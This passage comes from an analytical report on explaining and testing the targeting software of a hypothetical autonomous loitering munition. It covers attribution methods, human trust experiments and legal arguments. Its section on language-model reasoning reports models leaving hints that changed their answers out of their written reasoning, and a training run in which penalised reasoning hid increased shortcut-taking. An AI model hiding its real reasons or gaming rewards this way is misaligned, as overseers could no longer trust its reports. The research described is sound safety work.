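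None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* explains that the Hornet's software suggests what kinds of target it has found and the operator chooses between them. Its success rate therefore mainly measures navigation and steering, and doesn't show whether a failed attack hit an empty field or someone's home. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of launches.

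Together, the reports provide good evidence that terminal guidance helps drones get through jamming, but almost none about how often a weapon like the munition would pick the wrong vehicle.

### Settings where more of the evidence carries over

These problems affect some uses of autonomous weapons, such as air defence, much less. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that military planners value autonomy in air defence because people may react too slowly. A ship's defences search for fast incoming objects, physics limits how those objects can move, and radar can record every engagement. There are also fewer things nearby to hit by mistake. Suppose 18 missiles and two friendly aircraft approach at high speed. A system with the munition's 95% detection rate and the worse false-alarm rate of 5% would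 nominate 17.1 missiles and 0.1 aircraft on average, so more than 99% of its nominations would be correct.

This is a strong argument that some test results can hold up in war, but the limits of the setting still need checking each time. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with an advanced air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. People made that decision, but a machine tested only where there was no civilian traffic could make a similar mistake. Enemies also adapt. Euromaidan Press points out that Russia could reprogram its drones to swerve when an interceptor approaches, and so defeat software trained on their old flight paths.

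On land, a commander can get some of the same advantages by choosing an emptier area. If the square were a closed military zone with 50 vehicles, five of them radars, a 5% false-alarm rate would still give 4.75 correct nominations and 2.25 wrong ones. About 68% would be correct, twice the proportion in the crowded square with a 1% false-alarm rate. The enemy could lower this to about 15% by moving its 30 disguised vehicles into the zone. But nearly all the wrong nominations would then be decoys, so the army would waste munitions without hitting many buses.

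## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true

An engineer may blame the mistaken strike on the crane's mast-like boom when the network actually responded to the gravel under the crane or to a patch of glare. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output, and people cannot judge its faithfulness by how sensible it sounds.

Engineers have six main ways to produce explanations:

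| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A picture, the network and a label such as "radar" | Measure how strongly each pixel or region affects the score | A coloured overlay on the picture | It marks a place but not what the network recognised there |
| Shapley values | The network's scores with different pieces of evidence removed | Average what each piece adds to the score | A number for each piece | The network gives odd scores to pictures with pieces missing |
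| Counterfactual | A decision and facts that could have been different | Search for small changes that reverse the decision | "It would not have attacked if the boom had been raised" | Many unrelated changes reverse the decision |
| Concept-based method | Pictures labelled with named parts | Train the network to score the parts first, or look for them in its layers | "Mast 0.9, generator 0.2" | A part's score responds to something else |
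| Readable model | A few measurements | Apply short rules or weights | The rules themselves | The measurements come from a network nobody can read |
| Written reasoning | A question or picture for a language model | The model writes out steps before it answers | A paragraph of reasons | The text omits what influenced the answer |

### Heat maps

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, the amount by which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A program calculates it for every pixel and colours the most influential ones. This can go wrong when the network is already certain. Suppose the score equals an input x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 3, a small change makes no difference to the score, so the gradient is 0, even though x produced the entire score. The integrated gradients method instead averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to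 the real one. In this example, the average from 0 to 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the full score of 1.

Grad-CAM, another common method, works on one of the network's last layers, where each number summarises a whole region of the picture, so it produces smooth patches instead of speckles. But a red patch over the crane's boom shows at most that the region mattered. The network may have taken the boom for a mast, or it may respond to any long line of bright metal.

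### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised these values in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among the players in a game. In an explanation, the players are pieces of evidence and the gain is the rise in the network's score. If there are n pieces, and v(S) is the score when the network has only the pieces in a set S, the value of piece i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

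The sum runs over every set S of pieces that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The result is the average amount that piece i adds to the score, over all possible orders of adding the pieces.

Suppose a version of the munition also has a thermal camera. It gives a vehicle a radar score of 0.1 with no evidence, 0.5 with the vehicle's shape alone, 0.3 with its heat alone and 0.9 with both (these numbers are invented). Two pieces can arrive in two orders:

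| Order | Shape adds | Heat adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then heat | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Heat, then shape | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The investigator learns that shape contributed more than heat, and that together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The values do not show what would have prevented the attack. If this munition dives at a score of 0.8 or more, removing either shape or heat would have prevented the attack, so heat was as necessary as shape.

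A different network with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 would have the same Shapley values. With a threshold of 0.55, that network would attack on shape alone, whereas the first would not. The investigator should therefore ask for the four scores as well as the two Shapley values. Even the scores won't show which part of the shape mattered or whether the vehicle was a radar, since a crane with a warm engine could produce the same scores.

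Dividing a picture into 20 regions gives over a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also has to fill in the missing regions, for example with grey or a blur, and the choice affects the answer. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* that the method assumes features are independent, which makes its explanations unreliable for complex models. In the example, a lorry's heat never occurs without a lorry's shape, so the score of 0.3 may mean very little.

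### Counterfactuals, concepts and readable models

If a program searching for a counterfactual can alter any pixel, it will often find a speckle too faint to see that lowers the crane's score from, say, 0.98 to 0.40. This correctly describes the network but does not help anyone understand the strike. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, give the example of a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. People want to know whether brighter clothes would have helped, but the system's inputs are pixels, and experiments on pixels can lead to wrong conclusions about clothes. The researchers built a separate causal model for the game-playing programs they studied, using variables that people can name.

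They then had too many counterfactuals to choose from. The munition might have spared the crane if its boom had been raised, if a nearby radar had been silent or if the crew had drawn a smaller square. Druce and colleagues compare this to flowers that would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. Most people would mention only the gardener, but in 2021 researchers had no general way to automate that judgement.

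Concept-based methods limit explanations to terms that people pick in advance. Engineers might train the munition's network to score a mast, a generator and a lorry chassis, then calculate the radar score from those three scores alone. If the crane scored 0.9 for "mast", the investigator knows where the mistake happened, but not why the boom looked like a mast. A concept's score can also carry other information, for example if it is slightly higher on sand.

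A readable model needs no separate explanation. For example, an investigator can compare the munition's three radio measurements with the receiver's six stored limits by hand. Hand-written rules recognise vehicles in pictures much worse than neural networks do, so engineers sometimes fit a readable model to a network's answers instead. Even if the two models give the same answer for 95% of pictures, their answers may differ for the crane.

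### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular heat maps hardly depended on the network they were meant to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new maps at each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a faithful map should change. In another test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

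Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the weights did. Their maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. With integrated gradients, the numbers changed, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several layers. An investigator who saw a clear outline of a crane could easily mistake it for evidence of what the network had recognised.

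Later work made these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task, and that Guided Backprop passes on redesigned tasks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to networks that locate objects as well as label them, which is closer to what a weapon does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to an image network designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed substantially, as they should. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map may still mark the wrong cause.

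### Deleting the evidence

Testers can also delete the regions that a heat map marks as important and see how the score changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when testers delete the marked regions, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only the marked regions, and a small drop is good.

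Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations. Suppose the network gives a high score if it detects both the mast and its mounting, or both the generator and its cables. A map that marks the mast and the mounting does better on sufficiency, because the score stays high when testers keep only those parts. But the score also stays high when they delete those parts, because the generator and cables remain. A map that marks the mast and the generator does better on comprehensiveness, because deleting them breaks up both pairs and the score falls sharply, although keeping only them is not enough for a high score.

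*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that published measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. A manufacturer could therefore pick whichever measure favours its product, unless the buyer chooses one beforehand.

Deletion also creates pictures unlike any in the training data. The network might respond to a black rectangle over the crane's boom as if it were a shadow. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore checks whether the network's internal calculations on the altered picture resemble those on the original.

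### Planting a known cause

The most direct test is to make a network rely on something the testers know about. Engineers could add a small traffic cone to every training picture of a radar and to no others. They would train a copy of the network on these pictures, confirm that its scores fall when they remove the cone, and check whether the heat map marks the cone. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports a similar test in which only one of two objects in each picture determined the label, and the methods it examined marked that object. A method that finds a cone may still miss a subtler cause, such as a slight blur from one camera.

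Researchers can also intervene inside a network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined SHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, on 116 internal features of a language model. It compared SHAP's values with the effects of changing the features directly. The correlation for how much each feature mattered was only about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SHAP also did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An investigator would need that direction to know whether a hut beside the crane had made the attack more or less likely. The result may not apply to images, but it is a reason to test SHAP on the munition's own network before relying on it.

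### Explanations of military radar images

Shapley values can help to estimate how much a network relies on the ground when the vehicle is also visible, which Shaya's experiment with blanked-out vehicles doesn't show. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) divided each radar image into the target and its background and treated them as two players. The background accounted for 55.71% of the contribution to correct recognition in one network, and 34.45% and 25.99% in two others. The paper describes the method as a rough estimate.

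Engineers can use such figures to improve a network. *IRASNet* (2024) reports that its training method reduced the background's SHAP value to 0.06, compared with up to 0.36 for other methods. The improvement seems real, but SHAP values alone can't establish that. Testers should also move the same vehicles to new backgrounds and check that the scores don't drop.

More recently, researchers have tried to make the explanations clearer. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) proposes a heat map for radar target recognition, because existing ones miss parts of the target and lose detail. A map that covers the whole vehicle will look better to an analyst, but it will be less faithful if the network used only the shadow. *MTSGL* (2025) moves towards explanations based on concepts by training a network with annotations of an aircraft's structure. Armed forces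 do not appear to have published comparable tests on the networks in their fielded weapons.

### A language model's written reasoning

The invented munition contains no language model, but a future weapon might, and an investigator would find a paragraph of reasons easier to use than a heat map. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasoning that language models write before answering by inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others.

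In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what caused their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to particular answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer, so length is a poor sign of honesty.

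Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An investigator would therefore want the original reasoning, not just the answer the model gave its user.

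Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

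Anthropic's experiment and Google's training run suggest a mistake that a weapons developer could make, although neither concerned weapons. If engineers penalised a targeting model for writing "this may be a bus", it might stop writing the sentence and attack anyway.

Errors also occur when no one plants them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same answer to contradictory questions and supporting it with different arguments. But written reasoning can be useful even if it is incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do with similar inputs, and reports that models' explanations of their own behavior do this. If a weapon's model wrote that it attacked because of a mast, testers could apply this standard by removing the mast and checking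 whether the model still attacked.

A robot may also produce its text and its movements separately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes text that fits a robot's actions from text that helps to cause them. To tell the two apart, testers have to change the reasoning text and see whether the action changes. If they replace "bus ahead, turn away" with "road clear" and the drone still turns away, the original text probably didn't cause the turn.

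### Explaining a whole flight

A strike results from a series of actions, and an explanation of the last picture covers only one of them. Suppose that in minute 10 the munition passes a real radar under netting and scores it 0.96, just below the 0.97 threshold. It flies on, and in minute 31 it dives at the crane. A heat map of the last picture may help explain why the crane scored highly, but it cannot show that the munition was still searching because it had rejected the radar.

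*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three ways to explain a sequence of choices. Engineers can compare what happened with what other choices would have led to, find the moments that most affected the result, or build a simplified, readable model of the situations, actions and effects. For example, they could replay the munition's flight with a threshold of 0.95. The munition would dive at the real radar in minute 10 and never reach the crane, so the explanation should include that minute's near miss.

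The replay needs a record of what the sensors received, and it works only until the altered flight leaves the original path, because the munition took no pictures of places it didn't visit. If the change had sent the munition north instead of south, engineers would need a simulator for the rest of the flight, and any error in the simulator could make the explanation false.

People wrote the munition's rules for searching and diving, which makes its flights fairly easy to explain. Programs that learn their actions by trial and error are harder to explain. Druce and colleagues trained one to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It seemed to dodge them cleverly, and the researchers hoped to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy". But it did not react consistently when they changed the situation, and its scores fell sharply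 even when they removed all the enemies. The program had memorised moves for the situations it usually met, so its moves had no general reason behind them. It scored well in the ordinary game, and the researchers discovered this weakness because their explanations failed.

They found similar weaknesses in other learned programs, though training in more varied conditions helped. After training on 10,000 variants of another game, CoinRun, one type of program succeeded on 90% of new variants and another on 80%.

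### What DARPA's explainable AI programme achieved

Druce and colleagues did this work for DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Its teams worked on explaining recommendations to analysts and the actions of autonomous systems to operators.

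Some of its methods improved or checked the systems they explained. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes one that compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence from training, which raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with a network's training so that a chosen trigger causes a wrong answer. In September 2020, people using the tool did better than the automated systems then available. Such a tool could matter for the munition, because an enemy with access to its training pictures might tamper with them so that a painted symbol makes the network ignore a radar.

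About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, and they preferred systems that gave explanations. But people may like a false explanation as much as a true one. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

For their main study, Druce and colleagues used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players could hand some of their troops to an AI. Their system listed the factors behind each of the AI's actions, such as the number of enemies in one part of the map. After using this system, players understood the AI better and scored higher. An earlier version of the battle involved so many tactics that the researchers could not explain them to a non-expert in the hour available. Even the simpler AI was too complex to explain during play, so players had to study its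 decisions afterwards.

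## What explanations do for commanders, and whether to require them

The StarCraft players could study the AI's reasons only after the fighting was over. Soldiers face the same limit but may need the reasons sooner. The information they need and the time they have to read it depend on whether they are about to launch a weapon, are watching it attack, or want to find out why it hit the wrong target.

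### Before, during and after an attack

Before an attack, the commander has a few minutes to decide whether to send the munition to this square. An account of how the network scored a picture is no use yet, because the munition hasn't taken any. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal analysis of AI whose workings people cannot follow, argues that a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Nobody can expect the commander to trace an algorithm at that point. Two sentences about the munition might be enough: "In ordinary traffic, about one match in three is a radar. Do not launch near building sites, because the munition mistakes cranes for radars." Someone would need to have discovered the problem with cranes earlier, perhaps using explanations of how the network scored test pictures.

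*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) traces the term "explainable AI" to a US Army system for training infantry captains, which gave explanations about the soldiers' task but not about how the AI worked.

During the attack, the crew must decide whether to stop it. In the earlier example, they have three seconds to notice a bus and decide, which is too little time to read a paragraph. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed their responses. A heat map is quicker to look at but may not help. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes a picture of a dog for which a network produced two almost identical heat maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Plain video with a box around the vehicle would probably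 serve the crew better, because they could see that it was a bus. If jamming cuts the link, the crew will see neither the video nor a heat map.

After the attack, investigators may have weeks to find out which part failed, whether the rest of the stockpile has the same fault, and whether a person was to blame. Blame usually depends on what somebody knew or intended, and the software may not reveal that. *Algorithmic fog of war* cites an American trader convicted of manipulating a market with an algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that the trader had asked for a program that would do this. If a learning program had developed the strategy by itself, there would have been no such request. Similarly, a heat map of the crane might show what caused the network's error, but proof that the commander had read the warning about building sites would matter more in court.

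### Explained advice in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a crane, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken. A useful explanation would reduce both by helping people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

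Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this on 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 cars, with photographs, technical details and an AI's verdict. The researchers picked the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

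| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Decided correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People who saw more made better decisions, mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. The written explanations made people accept right advice nearly five percentage points more often but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate verdicts made people noticeably less likely to reject wrong advice. Even the best group did worse than the AI would have done alone.

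The gain therefore depends on how good the AI is. Suppose people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right only a third of the time, like the munition's network in the crowded square. With the overall verdict only, they would decide correctly in about

(68% + 2 × 44%) / 3 = 52%

of cases. With everything on display, the figure would be (77% + 2 × 35%) / 3 = 49%. The same explanations that helped the car buyers would then do slight harm. (People might also learn to distrust an adviser that was usually wrong, which this calculation ignores.)

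People who could see that the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed accepted the AI's advice more often, even though the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not make people more careful. A crew that sees a match from both the camera and the receiver would have better grounds for confidence, because the receiver screens out most false matches. But the crane parked beside a transmitting radar would also produce both matches, and the crew would be just as reassured.

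The form of an explanation also affects whether people follow an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), where people assessed tutoring with an AI's help, written reasoning made them more likely to accept its mistakes, but highlighting the relevant words did not. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, experienced tutors followed it 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When both groups saw written reasoning alone, they did not differ significantly, so fluent reasoning may cancel out some of the benefit of experience.

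Asking users whether they trust an AI with explanations is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who score sleep recordings gave an AI with explanations an average trust rating of 8.8, compared with 7.3 for one without and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One specialist performed below standard while relying on the explanations.

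Older results are similar. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that a popular explanation method had no perceivable effect on whether people trusted the AI at the right moments. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further. They also cite evidence that people rely on AI more sensibly when they can check its claim themselves, which is another reason to show the crew the vehicle.

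### Soldiers and cadets

Military staff might behave differently from car buyers because they have training and the stakes are higher. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer.

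On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 young people with some university education who had done the same task three years earlier. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18%, after allowing for age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. Training may account for the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The experiment also didn't test explanations, or whether cadets miss things when the AI gives no advice.

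*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest military experimental study of explanations. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

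This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence that explanations make strikes more lawful. The participants knew that nobody would die, and approving more strikes is an improvement only if the additional targets are valid. If the AI has mistaken a bus for a radar, an officer's reluctance to trust it may be the last safeguard. The car buyers and the soldiers started from different levels of trust, but extra information made both groups more willing to accept the AI's advice.

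Too much trust can also come from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could order its staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and even a well-calibrated officer would then have to do so. They think this distinction matters for Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people as targets in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

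These experiments are relevant to the officer who decides on the launch and to a crew that still has a video link. None of them covers the munition's final dive, which happens without human approval.

### The case for a duty to explain

Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, wants the law to require "explicability", meaning that people can understand and explain how a weapon functions. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the group argues that opaque technology makes it hard to predict particular outcomes and to hold anyone accountable for them. Civilian rules already require explanations for some people harmed by automated data processing, and weapons do much worse harm. Requiring explicability by law would prohibit some kinds of system. It would also give reviewers something to check during development and help courts judge how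 people used the weapons that remained legal.

The ICRC also treats explainability as important, and in 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this covers a weapon's effects, it is a milder demand than having to explain how the weapon works internally. A crew might be able to explain that the munition will hit at most one vehicle inside the square, and with what odds, without knowing how the network recognises a mast.

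Commanders have a duty to judge the likely harm before an attack. Supporters of a duty to explain also argue that nobody can make that judgement about a weapon they do not understand. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) called for militaries to make explainability a priority again, on similar grounds.

The first step of this argument is sound, because the law plainly requires foresight. The second is open to doubt, because an artillery officer can foresee how widely shells will scatter without knowing the chemistry of the propellant. Supporters can answer that shells behave regularly, so trials at two ranges are a good guide to a range in between, whereas a network may give two nearly identical pictures very different scores. Foreseeing what the munition will do therefore takes far more evidence. That is a reason to seek better evidence, but an explanation is only one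 kind of evidence.

The argument from accountability is stronger. If nobody could have foreseen a failure, it is hard to show that anybody intended it or was reckless. *Algorithmic fog of war* warns that opacity could therefore shield both users and designers from blame. A state could avoid some of this problem by punishing commanders who use a weapon outside its approved operating conditions, whatever the network was doing at the time. But an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that published Australian doctrine contains no standard for a commander who authorises a strike on an AI's recommendation, even though the decision may take less than 90 seconds.

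### Tested reliability as a substitute

Wood thinks the value of explanations is easy to exaggerate. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain little or no AI, and soldiers use them responsibly because they have learned when they work and when they don't. For more advanced weapons, Wood accepts that explanations help designers and people who trace faults, but argues that they have no value during an attack that nobody supervises. Before the attack, an account of everything that might affect what the weapon does would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out something that mattered.

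Armies also rely on human soldiers and combat dogs, whose minds they cannot inspect. A dog's handler knows from long practice when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but be worse at predicting what this one will do. Wood claims to recognise six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. On this view, an army should focus on training people with the particular system they will use. Wood fears that officials will treat explainability as a formality and then give the weapon to people who barely know it.

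The comparison with dogs works less well for the munition. A handler works with the same dog for years, usually stays close to it and can call it back. The munition flies once, and its crew may lose contact within minutes. The crew can get to know the model through simulated flights and reports from other units, but they get little feedback if nobody can check what earlier munitions hit. Soldiers are also more familiar with one another than with networks. An officer can guess that a tired sentry may fire at a noise, but few would guess that a network may mistake a folded crane for a radar. A soldier can also be questioned afterwards, though people do not always describe their own motives accurately.

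A more serious difficulty is that reliability figures hold only in the conditions tested. In the earlier example, rain and decoys cut the share of correct matches from about a third to 9%. Wood assumes that developers test in a wide range of conditions and set their weapons to avoid false matches, even if they miss some targets as a result. But an enemy will look for conditions the developers didn't test.

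Explanations have the same problem, since an engineer may learn nothing about how the network performs in rain from a heat map of a picture taken in sunshine. But they can help people decide what to test next. If engineers discover that the network responds to any long metal boom, they can predict trouble with cranes, fire engines and drilling rigs before testing any of them, which they couldn't do from reliability figures alone. If the explanation was false, the tests will show that too.

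A strict duty to explain could also lead to more deaths. Suppose the only recogniser that people can fully explain raises a false alarm on 3% of other vehicles, compared with 1% for the opaque network. A search of the whole square would then produce about 30 wrong matches on average instead of 10. *Algorithmic fog of war* accepts that such a trade-off may exist but still concludes that a state could not lawfully give up all interpretability for better performance. That conclusion is easier to accept for a weapon nobody can predict than for one that has done better than the alternatives in varied, hostile tests.

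Both sides cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to an account that Wood quotes, a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system were to blame. Kahn and colleagues say that the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew rejected its output. The crew's errors are opposite in the two accounts, but neither suggests that a description of the system's inner workings would have saved the aircraft.

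### Whether an unexplained process can discriminate

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

The legal test concerns what a weapon can do, so an explanation of how it works seems neither necessary nor sufficient for passing. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found that the M-87 Orkan rocket was indiscriminate when used against Zagreb, because it could not be aimed at specific targets there. How the rocket worked was well understood. A network that picked out radars almost perfectly in every setting where an army used it would discriminate between targets, even if no one could explain how it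 did so.

Boothby next raises a harder problem, that a system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later lead to disaster. A network that relied on the sand around the radars, for example, would do well on a desert range and might then attack a bus on a beach. Testers could catch this without an explanation by moving the vehicles to new ground, but they would first have to suspect that the network relied on the sand. Explanations can therefore provide evidence that a weapon will keep discriminating outside its tests.

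Boothby also replies to the point that humans make mistakes, arguing that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error but may never find out what went wrong inside an AI. This is a reason to want explanations after an attack even if good test results were enough to justify the launch.

### Explaining the limits

Several proposals fall between requiring an explanation of every decision and requiring none. *Algorithmic fog of war* recommends that engineers do most of the explanatory work during development, when they have time to find out what confuses the system, and give commanders their conclusions as plain restrictions. A card for the munition might state that it was tested over open country in dry weather but never in snow, and that it confuses cranes with radars. The card would also give the detection and false-alarm rates.

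The West Point experiment suggests that officers would pay attention to such a card. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The young members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, because the researchers had decided at random when its advice would be right. The cadets trusted the description, so an out-of-date card could mislead the officers who read it carefully.

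For a crew with a video link, Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The munition's screen might show no verdicts while the camera and receiver agree, and display "No radar signal. Two in three matches like this are wrong" (an invented figure) when they conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance that agreement gave the car buyers, but Mishra and colleagues have not yet tested it.

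Boothby expects states to demand more trustworthiness from systems whose mistakes would do more harm. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require complete confidence, while a system that sorts spare parts could remain largely opaque. States would need a way to measure trustworthiness before they could set such thresholds, and a score out of ten would be of little use if two testers could give the same munition a four and an eight.

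An army can at least measure whether a card works. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a suitable design. People received one of five introductions to an AI that classifies skin lesions, which differed in what they revealed about its limitations and performance. Each person then judged 15 cases, and the researchers compared their trust with the AI's performance. In a military version, officers would read different cards and decide whether to launch the munition into each of a series of squares, some with building sites or snow. The best card would be the one whose readers launched into the suitable squares and held back from the others, even if officers preferred a different card.

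## Records, investigations and checks by other states

A warning such as "the munition mistakes cranes for radars" may come from reconstructing an accident. To reconstruct one, investigators need to know what the sensors received, what the software did with that data and what the crew knew. They depend on records made at the time because they cannot question a network afterwards.

### What to record

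| Record | Example with the munition | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The camera's pictures and the receiver's measurements, each with a time | What the vehicle looked like, and whether the lens was dirty |
| Software version | The exact program and network weights, and the type of flight computer | Whether a replay uses the same weapon |
| Settings | The square, the time limit, the thresholds, and the list of clinics with its date | Whether the crew made a mistake at activation |
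| Scores and decisions | The score of every vehicle and the state of all five conditions in every cycle | Which condition wrongly held |
| Operator inputs | Who launched, what the screen displayed and which warnings they dismissed | What people knew |
| Communications | Every message sent or received, and every loss of contact | Whether a stop order came late or never arrived |
| Condition of the weapon | Clocks, power, navigation and self-tests | Whether a part failed |

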